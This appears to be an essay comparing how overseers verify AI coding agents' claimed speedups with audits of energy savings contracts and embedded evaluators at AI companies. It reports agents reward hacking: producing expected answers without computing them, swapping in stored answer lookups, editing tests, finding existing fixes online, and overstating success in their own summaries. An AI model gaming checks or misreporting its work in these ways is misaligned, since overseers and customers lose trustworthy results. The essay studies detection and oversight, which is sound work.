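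They reached this view after testing seven combinations of AI model and agent software on 12 long optimization tasks. Some initial results were so large that Cui and colleagues audited how the agents had obtained them. In seven cases, with recorded speedups as high as 492.8 times, they found shortcuts such as producing the expected answers without doing the calculation. They discarded one result and repeated the other six under stricter rules, which gave speedups of between 1.0 and 13.1 times. Some of the agents could therefore achieve large real gains on the same tasks without the shortcuts. Each combination ran each task only once. Only one expert reviewed the suspicious cases, and another might have classified some of them differently.

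Cui and colleagues propose replacing the benchmark's contents with equivalent ones and checking whether the same idea still helps. Deciding what counts as equivalent takes judgement. For example, Zhang and colleagues changed the numbers in their hidden tests but not the array sizes, because programmers legitimately write kernels for particular sizes.

The following example shows where the line between a real speedup and a gamed one might lie. A program takes 100 ms to read each invoice, and 95% of the customer's invoices have the same layout. An agent adds a fast route that reads this layout in 10 ms and leaves the rest to the old code.

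- On a test that contains only the common layout, the speedup is 100 ÷ 10 = 10 times.
- On the customer's real invoices, the average time is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 14.5 ms, and the speedup is 6.9 times.
- If the common layout's share later falls to half, the average time is 55 ms and the speedup is 1.8 times.

The fast route is good engineering because it gives correct results for every invoice and relies on a pattern in the customer's work, but a claim of "10 times faster" overstates the speedup. An agent that instead stored the answers to the test invoices might also report "10 times faster", even though its program would be no faster on new invoices.

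Storing answers can be legitimate. If a website receives the same question a thousand times a day, it makes sense to calculate the answer once and reuse it. But in a kernel that receives new numbers each time, a stored answer is wrong. An overseer can tell legitimate reuse from cheating by drawing fresh cases from the customer's actual workload, including its repetitions, and checking both the answers and the speed. Inspecting the code for suspicious shortcuts is less reliable. *PerfAgent* (2026) used an AI judge to detect reward hacking and warns that such a judge can miss subtle exploits and flag legitimate shortcuts.

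### Costs outside the measurement boundary

A program can pass every fresh test and still have drawbacks that the timer does not record. Efficient lamps have the same problem, because they give off less heat and the boiler has to make up the difference. The 1,000 lamps in the earlier example saved 105,000 kWh of electricity a year. Suppose a quarter of that energy had usefully warmed the building in winter. The boiler then has to supply another 26,250 kWh of heat. If it turns 80% of its fuel into heat, it burns about 32,800 kWh more gas, so the building saves only about 72,200 kWh overall. In summer the effect is reversed, because the air conditioning has less heat to remove.

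Speedup figures for GPU kernels often leave out increased memory use. Zhang and colleagues found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels had higher peak memory use than PyTorch. They warn that a kernel that is twice as fast but needs three times the memory could make a system run out of memory.

A kernel that finishes each job faster can still reduce the number of jobs the system completes per second. Suppose a GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory and each job needs 10 gigabytes for 100 ms. If jobs don't slow each other down, eight can run at once and the GPU completes 80 a second. A new kernel finishes a job in 50 ms but needs 30 gigabytes, so only two jobs fit and the GPU completes 40 a second, half as many as before.

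A benchmark can also miss work done before the timer starts. If a program spends ten seconds building a table at startup, and each query then takes 20 ms instead of 100 ms, the speedup per query is 5x, but the program has to answer 125 queries to make up the ten seconds. A busy server would do that within seconds, but a script that answers one query per run would take a hundred times as long as before.

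### Kernels that speed up alone but not in training

One remedy is to time the whole system instead of only the part the agent optimized. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) mainly compares agents' results on visible and hidden tests of correctness, but an appendix reports an earlier study of speed. Three AI models optimized 43 kernels for up to 100 steps each. During the search, the agent saw only how fast a kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernel into programs that train neural networks and measured training speed.

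In 73.8% of the cases, the kernel was faster by itself but training was no faster, or the training test failed. Zhao and colleagues count all of these as reward hacking. That is probably too broad, because a genuine improvement to a small part of a program hardly affects the total. If a kernel takes up a share f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

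If a kernel takes 2% of training time and becomes twice as fast, the overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.98 + 0.01), or about 1.01 times. A 2% variation in measured time between runs can easily hide this improvement. Timing the whole training run can therefore miss small gains, just as a whole-building meter can.

The rate also doesn't measure intent, though a customer who paid for faster training wouldn't get it either way. The gap between the share of tasks with a faster kernel and the share with faster training grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. A longer search may find more tricks, but it may also find more real improvements to kernels that are too minor to affect training speed much.

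Asking the agent to review its own work for reward hacking gave mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues triggered a review after each apparent improvement, the reward hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernel problems but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a separate set of algorithm problems.

Several of the same researchers, at the company Weco AI, later tested agents that had rewritten their own code. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent over eight days. The system kept seven, each because the new version scored higher on data that the agent being rewritten had never seen. None of the scored tasks involved GPU kernels.

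The researchers then gave kernel problems to three agents from this lineage and tested the resulting kernels in 38 pairings of a kernel with a training program. They counted a pairing as reward hacking if the kernel had a speedup of more than 1.02x when run by itself but crashed in training or kept less than half of that speedup.

| Agent | Reward-hacking rate | Pairings out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
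| Original agent | 55% | 21 |
| Version kept at step 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Final version, from step 85 | 32% | 12 |
| Agent that Weco's engineers built | 39% | 15 |

The fall from 55% to 32% is encouraging, since self-improvement could instead have made the agent better at exploiting tests. Choosing versions by their results on hidden data may have helped, because a trick that works only on visible data would not improve those results. The final version also adds a reminder to its coding instructions that the score will be based on private data. But Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which changes lowered the rate, and all three figures come from a single run. The final version leads the engineers' agent by only three pairings, which could be chance.

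### What the rates can tell an overseer

Published rates of reward hacking differ by a factor of more than 100. The lowest comes from *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that optimize scientific and AI programs. Its grader times each program on new inputs that the agent cannot predict. It flagged 54 of 10,633 submissions (0.5%) for inspection.

| Study | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
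| *HPCAgent-Bench* | 0.5% of submissions | Answers suspicious enough to inspect |
| *INFERENCEBENCH* | 6.1% of runs | Violations that an AI judge found |
| Thaman, performance tasks | 0% to 15.8%, depending on the model | Exploits that fixed rules found in the logs |
| Lin and colleagues | 14.5% of submissions | Submissions flagged for reward hacking |
| Srikanth and colleagues | 32% to 55% of pairings | Kernels that lost over half of their speedup in training, or crashed |
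| Zhao and colleagues, kernels | 73.8% of cases | Faster kernels without faster training |

These numbers cannot be used to rank agents, because the studies used different models, tasks and time limits and counted different things, from suspicious answers to improvements that made no difference in a larger program. Even within one study, the rate can depend on how many attempts the agent makes. Many agents write dozens of candidate programs and keep the one with the best score. If each candidate has a 1% chance of containing an exploit that outscores every legitimate program, the chance that at least one of 100 candidates contains such an exploit, and that the agent therefore keeps one, is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

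Zhao and colleagues saw this happen in a task about correctness. An agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search replaced it with a program that looked up stored answers and passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones.

A benchmark can also give an unreliable speedup when nobody has exploited it. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a test of the official solutions to 740 tasks from three benchmarks on four common types of Google Cloud machine. The solutions met their benchmark's own standard on every machine for 411 of 498 tasks in SWE-fficiency, 39 of 102 in GSO and 11 of 140 in SWE-Perf, where many solutions hardly changed the running time. An agent's 1.1-fold speedup on one machine may therefore disappear on the customer's machine.

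Benchmarks are good evidence that agents can produce each kind of false speedup, and that passing a correctness test does not rule one out, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use. In a benchmark, the agent usually has one number to improve and may try for hours. A developer at work more often wants a program that is fast enough, and colleagues may read the changes. Both differences should make false speedups less common. But few companies write hidden tests or use a judge to inspect each run, so more of the false speedups would go undetected.

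A company could estimate what share of its accepted speedups are false by choosing 50 at random and timing the old and new versions of the code on recent real requests. If all 50 were confirmed, the company could be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of all its accepted speedups were false.

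## Who checks the claim

Retiming 50 accepted speedups is a useful check only if someone other than the agent picks the 50 and retimes them. Claims of energy savings need the same separation, and checking them involves calculating the result, witnessing the measurements, and reviewing the finished report.

A witness and a reviewer catch different errors. In the example of the 1,000 lamps, suppose the contractor reports that the old lamps drew 60 watts each when its meter read 52. The new lamps draw 25 watts and burn for 3,000 hours a year, so the contractor reports a saving of 105,000 kWh instead of 81,000. A reviewer who has only the report will find the arithmetic correct, but a witness who had read the meter would know that the 60 was wrong. If the contractor instead wrote down 52 and later typed 60 into its spreadsheet, the witness would have seen nothing wrong, but a reviewer could find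 the mistake by comparing the spreadsheet with the meter record.

If the contractor does all three tasks, they can carry one mistaken belief through all of them. For example, an honest engineer who trusts the label on an old lamp may enter 60 watts without looking closely at the meter, and then see nothing odd in the total.

### Seven federal projects

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs US federal office buildings through its Public Buildings Service (PBS). The GSA Office of Inspector General's *PBS's $1.7 Billion Energy Savings Performance Contracts* (2020) covers seven of the 15 performance contracts PBS awarded between December 2010 and April 2014. The auditors picked the seven by judgement, so the results can't be projected onto the other eight, but the seven made up about 90% of the total value.

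In Los Angeles, GSA's database of energy use showed shortfalls of over $539,000 in three years. The contractor's reports for the same years showed none, and GSA relied on those reports to pay in full. Officials could not explain why nobody had looked into the difference. They told the auditors that the project was doing well in the current year and would produce a surplus to cover the earlier shortfalls, but federal rules don't allow one year's surplus to offset another year's shortfall.

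For a project in Silver Spring and New Carrollton, Maryland, the contract required the contractor to calculate savings from utility bills. The contractor had guaranteed savings of $2,701,713, but the bills showed $2,595,127. GSA approved full payment without comparing the bills with the contractor's calculation, so it overpaid by $106,586. The gap is only 4% of the guarantee, well within the usual error of an energy baseline, so it is weak evidence that the equipment underperformed. But the parties had agreed to base payment on the bills, and anyone who had them could have found the shortfall by subtracting.

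Both projects also counted savings on operations and maintenance. In Los Angeles, the contractor installed hand dryers that were supposed to save over $69,000 a year on paper towels. The towels stayed in the bathrooms, and nobody checked whether people used fewer of them. In Maryland, the contractor guaranteed over $2 million in maintenance savings over 22 years. GSA had to pay its maintenance firm less to get those savings, but three years into the project it had not changed the firm's contract and could not find the original. The contractor had also claimed $64,758 a year for replacing fewer bulbs and ballasts. Energy Department guidance required it to deduct the roughly $32,000 already budgeted for that work, but it did not. Over 22 years, that mistake would overstate the savings by about $704,000.

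On six of the seven projects, government staff had not witnessed the measurements as required. In St. Louis, they witnessed the post-installation checks for only one of 12 energy measures. Reviewers there found that the contractor had skipped some measurements and that its first annual report left old problems unresolved. GSA still paid in full because the contractor had concluded that it met the guarantee. GSA had left most of the checking to its regional offices, and its central office had two dedicated staff for 23 contracts worth over $2.3 billion.

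The head of the Public Buildings Service agreed with the auditors' recommendations but pointed out that federal guidance does not require an agency's accounts to prove that it received the savings. The auditors replied that the same guidance lets agencies pay contractors only from "real savings" that reduce the agencies' expenses.

The service's head had a reasonable point about energy. If the Los Angeles buildings had taken in more staff or stayed open longer, GSA could have spent more than planned and still have saved energy against a properly adjusted baseline. So the database doesn't prove the contractor wrong, although the $539,000 gap was a good reason to investigate. The auditors have a stronger case on the paper towels and the maintenance contract. Those claimed savings were money GSA would stop spending, so purchase records or a lower contract price would have confirmed them.

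### Witnesses who did not read the meter

In September 2022, the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2022) concluded, after limited testing, that GSA had taken appropriate action. That month, a contractor signed forms recording baseline lighting measurements in four federal buildings in Texas. The Inspector General's *PBS Should Improve Its Oversight of the Energy Savings Performance Contract* (2025) reports that GSA witnessed those measurements and others at six buildings in Louisiana.

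The contract required GSA staff to witness the measurements and confirm that they were accurate. A 2020 GSA policy let contractors help with witnessing but not sign for the government. In Texas, the four people who signed as government witnesses worked for contractors that operated and maintained the buildings. Three had escorted the energy contractor without looking at the power meter, and the fourth had not gone along. The GSA project manager who countersigned in December had not been there either, and was not certain that the four had witnessed anything.

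GSA's own employees signed the forms in Louisiana. Three of them, who covered five of the six buildings, told the auditors they had not checked the meter readings. They thought their job was to escort the visitors, and nobody had trained them to do anything else.

The project's lighting was supposed to save $503,263 in its first year, measured against these readings. Each form had signature lines for the person who took the readings, the contractor's witness and the government's witness. A later reviewer would have seen three signatures and assumed that the government had checked the numbers. A witness's own note or photograph of the meter display would be better evidence than a signature, because it is hard to produce without looking at the meter.

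GSA agreed to train its witnesses and keep contractors from signing on their behalf. It also said it expected to revise its policy to suit its new structure and available resources.

Other agencies had similar problems. *VA Should Validate Contractor Energy Baseline and Savings Estimates* (2023), a report by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) Office of Inspector General, covers four medical facilities chosen at random from 13 with energy savings contracts. None could show that its staff had witnessed the baseline measurements or independently checked the calculations. In Little Rock, an energy manager signed the witnessing form for new lighting in April 2022, long after the contractor had installed it. In Fayetteville, North Carolina, the only recorded comment on the estimated savings from new plumbing was about a rounding error. The department agreed to write procedures for witnessing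 and to keep the records.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management of Energy Savings Performance Contract Delivery Orders* (2009) covers four of the Energy Department's largest contracts. At Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, the department kept paying for energy improvements in four buildings after demolishing them. The contractor there reported identical savings five years in a row. It measured the equipment's operating hours every year, as the contract required, but left the measurements out of its calculations.

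For six years, another contractor at Pantex, a nuclear weapons plant in Texas, used estimates where the contract called for measurements. The department paid it $3.4 million without verifying the savings. That included $160,000 for measurement work that the contractor had not done as agreed. Managers promised to improve oversight but objected, correctly, that the whole $3.4 million would be at risk only if the equipment wasn't working. The department still could not say how much the equipment had saved.

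### Why the customer may not look

Much of this is due to a lack of time and training. The GSA project manager in Texas had tried to spare building managers the extra work of witnessing. Ten of the 15 people who answered the Energy Department auditors' questionnaire said they had received no training or too little to manage the contracts properly.

At Pantex, though, managers knew about a problem and didn't act on it. The contractor had installed energy-saving laundry equipment, which stopped working in May 2003 after one year. In 2006 the plant's internal auditors reported the problem and recommended that managers repair the equipment or remove it from the contract. Managers did neither until the inspector general's auditors arrived about three years later. Acting when the equipment failed would have saved at least $565,000.

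An official who championed a project has reasons not to investigate a warning like that. Confirming a shortfall means admitting that the project isn't paying for itself and starting a dispute with a contractor that the agency may have to work with for another 15 years. Any money recovered goes to the agency, while the official has to answer for the failure. If nobody investigates, the project remains a success on paper, perhaps until the official has moved to another job.

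None of these audits shows that an official ignored a shortfall for this reason, and an understaffed office would leave the same gaps in its files. The incentive can also affect officials acting in good faith, because busy people tend to put off a task that can only bring bad news.

People who inherit a project have less reason to defend it. At the VA's Palo Alto medical center, the current energy manager told the auditors she doubted that her predecessor could have validated the contractor's estimates with the documents on file. An agency could therefore give the review to someone who had no part in approving the project. A company could do the same with an AI agent, since the manager who argued for buying it is a poor judge of how many hours it saved.

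### How much checking is worth paying for

Checks cost money, and a missing signature does not mean there were no savings. Walker and Hattery (2024) make this case in *Resource for Auditing Energy Saving Performance Contracts (ESPC)*, after reviewing 30 audits for the Energy Department office that supports these contracts. In many of the cases the office re-examined, they write, the records were poor but the savings were real. A building manager who already reviews the control system's data may learn nothing by watching a contractor download it. They also note that lighting usually keeps saving as much as it did at first, while savings from control settings can disappear when someone changes the settings.

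However, some of the evidence that the savings were real comes from reviews of annual reports that the contractors wrote. National totals have the same weakness, since Oak Ridge National Laboratory compiled its fiscal year 2020 figures from 195 contractor reports on 189 projects. Rereading such reports would not reveal a baseline that was too high from the start.

Walker and Hattery cite guidance that agencies should concentrate their witnessing on the measures with the most savings or complexity. This is sensible because a check is worth making if

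chance of finding an error × money the check would save > cost of the check

GSA will pay more than $1.15 billion over 20 years for its largest project, at White Oak in Maryland, or about $57.5 million a year. If the contractor overstated the savings by 1%, GSA would overpay by about $575,000 a year, enough to cover the salaries of several engineers. A 1% overstatement in the project on St. Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, would cost about $125,000 over the whole contract. White Oak therefore deserved the closest attention, but GSA's staff did not witness the post-installation measurements there, and the auditors found no written review of the third annual report.

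The timing of a check also matters. An agency can recalculate an annual report years later if it has the data, but it can witness the baseline measurements only while they are being taken. An afternoon spent checking the meter at that point protects every later payment based on the reading.

If an agency checks only the large items, a contractor that knows the threshold can put its doubtful savings below it. Federal agencies that find a shortfall deduct it from the next year's payments, so short of a fraud case, the contractor loses only money that it wasn't owed. A contractor that hides a $10,000 shortfall in a small item with a one in ten chance of being checked gains $9,000 on average. To remove that gain, the agency would have to charge a penalty of at least $90,000 on top of the repayment, or check small items much more often.

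### What an agent's own report is worth

A coding agent may change a program, run the tests and then report in a summary that the job is done. The agent alone has then calculated the result, watched the measurement and reviewed the report. An overseer can still use the summary to see which files changed and which tests to repeat.

An agent's reports of success are more informative when it also admits its failures. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and fails at ten. If it reports success on all 100, its reports are right 90% of the time, but the overseer can't use them to identify which tasks failed. If it admits five of the failures, it reports success on 95 tasks, and 90 of those reports (94.7%) are correct.

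An overseer can't calculate either percentage from the agent's reports alone. Someone has to check a sample of the tasks independently, and the sample should include difficult ones, since Thaman found more exploits on those.

A second AI model can review the work cheaply, but it needs the log of what the first agent did. If it reads only the agent's summary, it has no record to check the claims against.

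### What logs add to a pass or fail

A pass-or-fail score records whether the agent's final answer passed the test, while a log also records the commands the agent ran, the files it opened and the results it saw. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used an AI tool to search the logs of its past evaluations for cheating. People then confirmed each case in which cheating had earned a pass, and CAISI published the results in late 2025.

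| Test | What the agent had to do | How some agents passed |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 tasks | Break into software and find a secret string | GPT-5 found the answer online in three instances and o3 in one |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Fix a real bug in an open-source program | o3 read a later version of the program on two tasks, and o4-mini wrote code that satisfied the tests without a proper fix on five |
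| CVE-Bench, 15 tasks | Attack a server through a particular security flaw | Several models caused the required damage in another way |

In one CVE-Bench task, the agent had to send a request written to trap the server in an endless loop. GPT-4o instead streamed random data to the server until it stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server was down.

The effect of false passes on scores varied by benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini's five false passes were 1% of the tasks, so removing them would barely change its score. On CVE-Bench, more than one model found a loophole in at least three of the 15 tasks. A model that passed three tasks that way would raise its score by 20 percentage points without exploiting the intended flaws.

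CAISI found that failed attempts at cheating were much more common in the logs than successful ones. Every model CAISI examined on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret string, and none guessed right. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found eight instances of o4-mini editing the tests. The edits didn't affect the scores because the grader restores the original tests before scoring. A company that runs whatever tests are in the project folder would not have this protection, so it can learn about a weakness in its own checks from a failed attempt on a benchmark.

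CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so these counts are a poor guide to how often agents cheat in late 2026.

Deciding what counts as cheating takes judgement as well. CAISI had left internet access on so that agents could install the software they needed, and o3 used it to look up someone else's fix for the bug. Doing that at work would save a programmer's employer time, but it spoils the result on SWE-bench Verified, because the test should measure whether an agent can fix a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

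A log is useful as evidence only if the agent cannot alter it, so the overseer should record it on a system the agent has no permission to change. Even a complete log doesn't contain the baseline. An auditor can use it to confirm that an agent answered a customer's question, but not to determine whether the customer would have found the answer anyway, just as sales records could not show what American Efficient's payments had caused.

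### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outsiders usually can't see the records behind an AI company's published claims about the outcomes of its own work, such as the share of research that its model led. Some companies now let selected outsiders see more. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on an Anthropic risk report, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, along with a draft of an internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR was reviewing a finished report and relied largely on what Anthropic sent.

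Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices. They can use internal tools, so they may be able to look for evidence themselves and watch some of the work as it happens.

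OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. OpenAI's earlier *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm claims about safety or add evidence to them.

Evaluators can publicly correct a company's claim only if they are allowed to publish their findings. As recently as June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the final decision on publication. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) and OpenAI's announcement describe newer, looser terms.

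| Arrangement | Can the evaluators publish? | What the company can do first |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Only with OpenAI's approval | Its communications and legal team reviews and approves the text |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto | Require redactions of certain sensitive findings |
| Four organisations at OpenAI, November 2026 | Yes, independently | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

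When a company has the right to approve a report before publication, even a favourable report is less informative, because readers don't know whether the company would have approved an unfavourable one. Suppose evaluators write six favourable reports and four critical ones, and the company blocks half of the critical ones. Readers then see six favourable reports out of eight, or 75%, when only 60% of the reports written were favourable. METR at least disclosed OpenAI's right of approval at the top of its post, so readers could take it into account.

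Redactions do less harm if the evaluator can see the hidden text and say whether it matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where it notes otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. A reader who trusts METR then knows that the missing passages would not overturn the result. Without such a statement, a company could remove the one number that contradicts its claim, and readers would not know that the redaction mattered.

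Delay can make an accurate report useless. If evaluators finish testing an AI agent in February but publish in May, a customer who must decide in March whether to renew it won't have their findings. OpenAI has the right only to request a delay, not to impose one, but an evaluator that wants to keep its access may find a request hard to refuse.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published a month before Anthropic's announcement, includes that dependence on access among its objections. It argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company, but friendships are harder to exclude in a small field.

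METR's right to publish without a veto partly addresses this criticism, because Anthropic can't suppress a finding once METR has it. Anthropic can still end the arrangement, though doing so after a critical report would attract attention. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

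Giving evaluators access also doesn't guarantee that anyone else can test their conclusions. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. For example, Anthropic could give two groups of evaluators the same random sample of research records and have each judge separately how much of the work Claude had led. Readers could then see how closely the two groups agreed.

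Independent evaluators still have to estimate what would have happened without the AI. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models varied widely depending on the analysis used, even though METR did not stand to gain from a high number.

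## Baselines that are harder to game

An independent evaluator can repeat every measurement correctly and still reach the wrong answer if the agent has already distorted the baseline. Overseers can make distortion harder by choosing a baseline that the agent cannot affect, or one that the agent would have to spend money to distort. Both remedies have drawbacks, and neither fully prevents gaming.

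### Recording the baseline first

Suppose a company plans to buy a coding agent to speed up its order system. Before it asks vendors for bids, it copies the current program, picks 200 real orders at random, times the program on them and stores everything where no vendor or agent can change it. It also writes down how it will calculate the speedup, which orders it will leave out and what would justify an adjustment. The company can also send the vendors a hash of these files, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character, so that it can later prove the files are the originals.

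The agent can't change those timings, so it gains nothing by making the "before" case look worse. The paper mills in Maine could not have profited from turning down their generators if the grid operator had set their baselines from readings taken before the programme began.

The surprise works only once, because by the second contract vendors know that the company measures how long its orders take shortly before asking for bids. An agent already at work there could slow the system down before that measurement. An archived baseline also goes out of date as conditions change, and the parties then have to negotiate adjustments again.

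The overseer should archive the method along with the data, because small choices made later can change the result a great deal. *On their best performance* (Torok, Rudolph and colleagues) describes Californian programmes that pay contractors for savings measured at customers' meters. The utility Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) ran four of them and filed official savings claims, then had its measurement contractor overhaul the method and recalculate. For 2021, the recalculated electricity savings were 16%, 43% and 59% of the claims for the three residential programmes, and 135% for the business programme. Outside evaluators then included two business sites that PG&E had left out, and the business programme's savings fell from 13.8 million kWh to 8.6 million.

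These programmes began before California's regulator required a measurement plan in advance. There is no sign that PG&E chose its methods to make its results look better, since three of the four revisions lowered its figures and the evaluators confirmed those three almost exactly. A rule against changing methods would have kept in place a claim about six times too high. Archiving a method stops people from choosing one after seeing the results, but it doesn't ensure that the method is right. An overseer who finds a mistake in an archived method can publish the result with and without the correction, so that everyone can see how much difference it made.

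### Standards and comparison groups

An overseer can also compare results with an outside standard instead of the claimant's past. California has usually credited new equipment only with savings beyond what the building code requires. A contractor can't inflate this baseline by running the old boiler badly, because the old boiler doesn't enter the calculation. The standard also keeps some free riders from getting credit for savings the code already requires of anyone replacing a boiler.

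Paying only for savings beyond the code means that some real savings earn nothing. An owner may keep repairing an inefficient boiler for another 20 years, and the payment may be too small to persuade them to replace it. A 2015 state law therefore led California to let some programmes measure savings against a building's actual past energy use. This reopened the question of what owners would have done anyway. Torok and colleagues report that roughly half of the projects at individual commercial and public sites appeared to achieve savings that owners would not otherwise have pursued, and that there was less evidence for the other half.

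A comparison group replaces the standard with the results of similar customers who did not take part. Say a contractor's homes used 100 kWh a week before the work and 90 afterwards, while similar homes went from 100 to 97. The usual calculation subtracts one change from the other:

(100 − 90) − (100 − 97) = 7 kWh

The two sides don't have to argue about the weather, electricity prices or a pandemic, provided these affected both groups equally. But the formula still includes the customers' earlier usage, which the contractor can inflate. If the contractor gets them to waste 5 kWh a week before the work, the first bracket becomes 105 − 90 and the calculated saving rises to 12. Comparing only the later readings gives 97 − 90 = 7 with or without the earlier waste. That comparison is right only if the two groups would have used the same amount without the work, so the overseer has to match them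 on readings from before the contractor had a reason to interfere.

Contractors can still choose their customers. In a webinar from NEEP (2019), a US energy-efficiency organisation, the contractor Franklin Energy explained that it bears the financial risk and therefore limits its programme to high-potential customers, identified from the previous year's meter data. This targeting is sensible, but it can also pick homes whose use was unusually high that year and would have fallen without any help. Other homes with equally high use that year are a better baseline for them than the average neighbour. NRDC's *Can Paying-For-Performance Increase Energy Savings?* also warns that contractors may take only the cheapest savings. Several early programmes got most of their savings from lighting.

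The evidence on paying for metered savings is mixed. Two of PG&E's three residential programmes saved about 7% of each home's electricity, while somewhat similar conventional programmes saved less than 1%. Evaluators could not distinguish the third programme's savings from zero. At individual commercial and public sites, where engineers had no comparison group, evaluators confirmed 71% of the claimed savings, or 81% after allowing for data-entry mistakes. They had confirmed 59% for comparable conventional projects. Torok and colleagues still think strategic behaviour is a serious possibility at these sites, because meter readings combine the project's effect with that of any unreported change made during the installation.

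A pilot in Oregon shows how difficult a metered baseline can be to run. Energy Trust of Oregon's *Residential Pay for Performance Pilot Evaluation Report* (2021) describes a bonus for contractors whose projects saved more than the standard estimate, after adjustment for the weather and a comparison group. In the first batch, 56% of one contractor's projects and 39% of another's turned out to be ineligible, most often because the utility account had changed and there was too little earlier data. Contractors received the bonus a year after each batch closed and did not change how they worked while they waited. Nearly half of the homes where one contractor had installed ductless heat pumps used more electricity than before, probably because some families now had cooling for the first time or had stopped burning wood. Energy Trust ended the pilot early. Wyman, one of its managers, later listed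 the complexity of comparison groups and contractors' need for certainty about payment among the lessons.

### Making an exaggerated baseline expensive

Customers often know better than a grid operator how much power they are about to use. Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues (2019), in *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism*, let customers state their own baselines and make exaggeration costly. The scheme works as follows:

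1. The operator recruits several groups of customers, each large enough to deliver the whole reduction it needs. It announces the chance *c* that it will call any given customer, a reward *r* for each kWh of reduction, and a penalty.
2. Each customer reports a baseline *f*, the amount it expects to use if the operator doesn't call it.
3. When power is scarce, the operator picks one group at random and tells its members to cut their use.
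4. A called customer receives *r* for every kWh below its report. An uncalled customer receives nothing and pays (*f* − actual use)² ÷ 2λ, where a smaller λ means a harsher penalty.

The customer has to report before it knows whether the operator will call it. An extra kWh in the report earns *c* × *r* on average, and without a penalty the customer would report as much as it could get away with. With the penalty, the extra kWh also costs (1 − *c*) × (*f* − actual use) ÷ λ on average. The customer raises its report until the cost equals the gain. If it would cut its use by *s* kWh for each dollar per kWh of reward, the result is

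inflation of the baseline = (*s* + λ) × *r* × *c* ÷ (1 − *c*)

Suppose a household would normally use 8 kWh during an event. The reward is $0.30 and *s* is 10, so the household cuts its use by 3 kWh when called. With λ at 5, missing the report by 1 kWh costs 10 cents and missing it by 2 kWh costs 40 cents.

| Chance of a call | Groups to recruit | Reported baseline | Payment for a real cut of 3 kWh |
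|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 8.05 kWh | $0.91 |
| 10% | 10 | 8.5 kWh | $1.05 |
| 25% | 4 | 9.5 kWh | $1.35 |

The operator would pay $0.90 with a baseline that hadn't been gamed, so at a 10% chance it overpays by 15 cents. In the same model, a baseline averaged from recent days and then adjusted to the day before the event would be inflated by more than *s* × *r*, or 3 kWh, and the operator would pay at least twice what the cut was worth. But rare calls are expensive because the operator has to recruit and meter a hundred groups to use one.

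The formula assumes that customers maximise their expected gain, that each extra kWh is worth steadily less to them, and that they know their normal use on average. Even then, an honest household's use will sometimes differ from its report, for example because a guest arrives, and the penalties might make the household leave. Muthirayan and colleagues therefore allow a margin of error without a penalty. This can increase the exaggeration by the full margin, so a margin of 1 kWh could raise it in the example from 0.5 kWh to 1.5 kWh, half the size of the real cut.

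The same equations imply a larger problem. An uncalled household can shrink its penalty by using more power, and with a 10% chance of being called, it uses 0.33 kWh more than normal. There are nine such households for each one the operator calls, so together they use an extra 3 kWh, which cancels the entire cut. Muthirayan and colleagues recognise that uncalled customers may use more power and rely on a low *c* to limit this. A low *c* reduces each household's extra use but increases the number of uncalled households in proportion. In this model, their total extra use therefore always equals the cut, and the operator pays nearly the right price for a reduction that does not relieve the grid.

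Real households may not behave this way, since the extra power saves each less than two cents. But a controller that automatically minimises the bill would, and Muthirayan and colleagues expect such software to handle the reporting.

Vuelvas and colleagues' contract uses a different penalty, charging an uncalled customer for its reported baseline even if it uses less. In their example, with a true baseline of 8 kWh and a 10% chance of a call, the formula gives a report of 8.67 kWh. (The paper puts the exaggeration at 11%, but 0.67 kWh is 8% of the baseline.) Above a 46% chance, the customer does best by reporting the maximum allowed, 16 kWh. The extra use by uncalled customers cancels the cut here too when the chance is below 46%.

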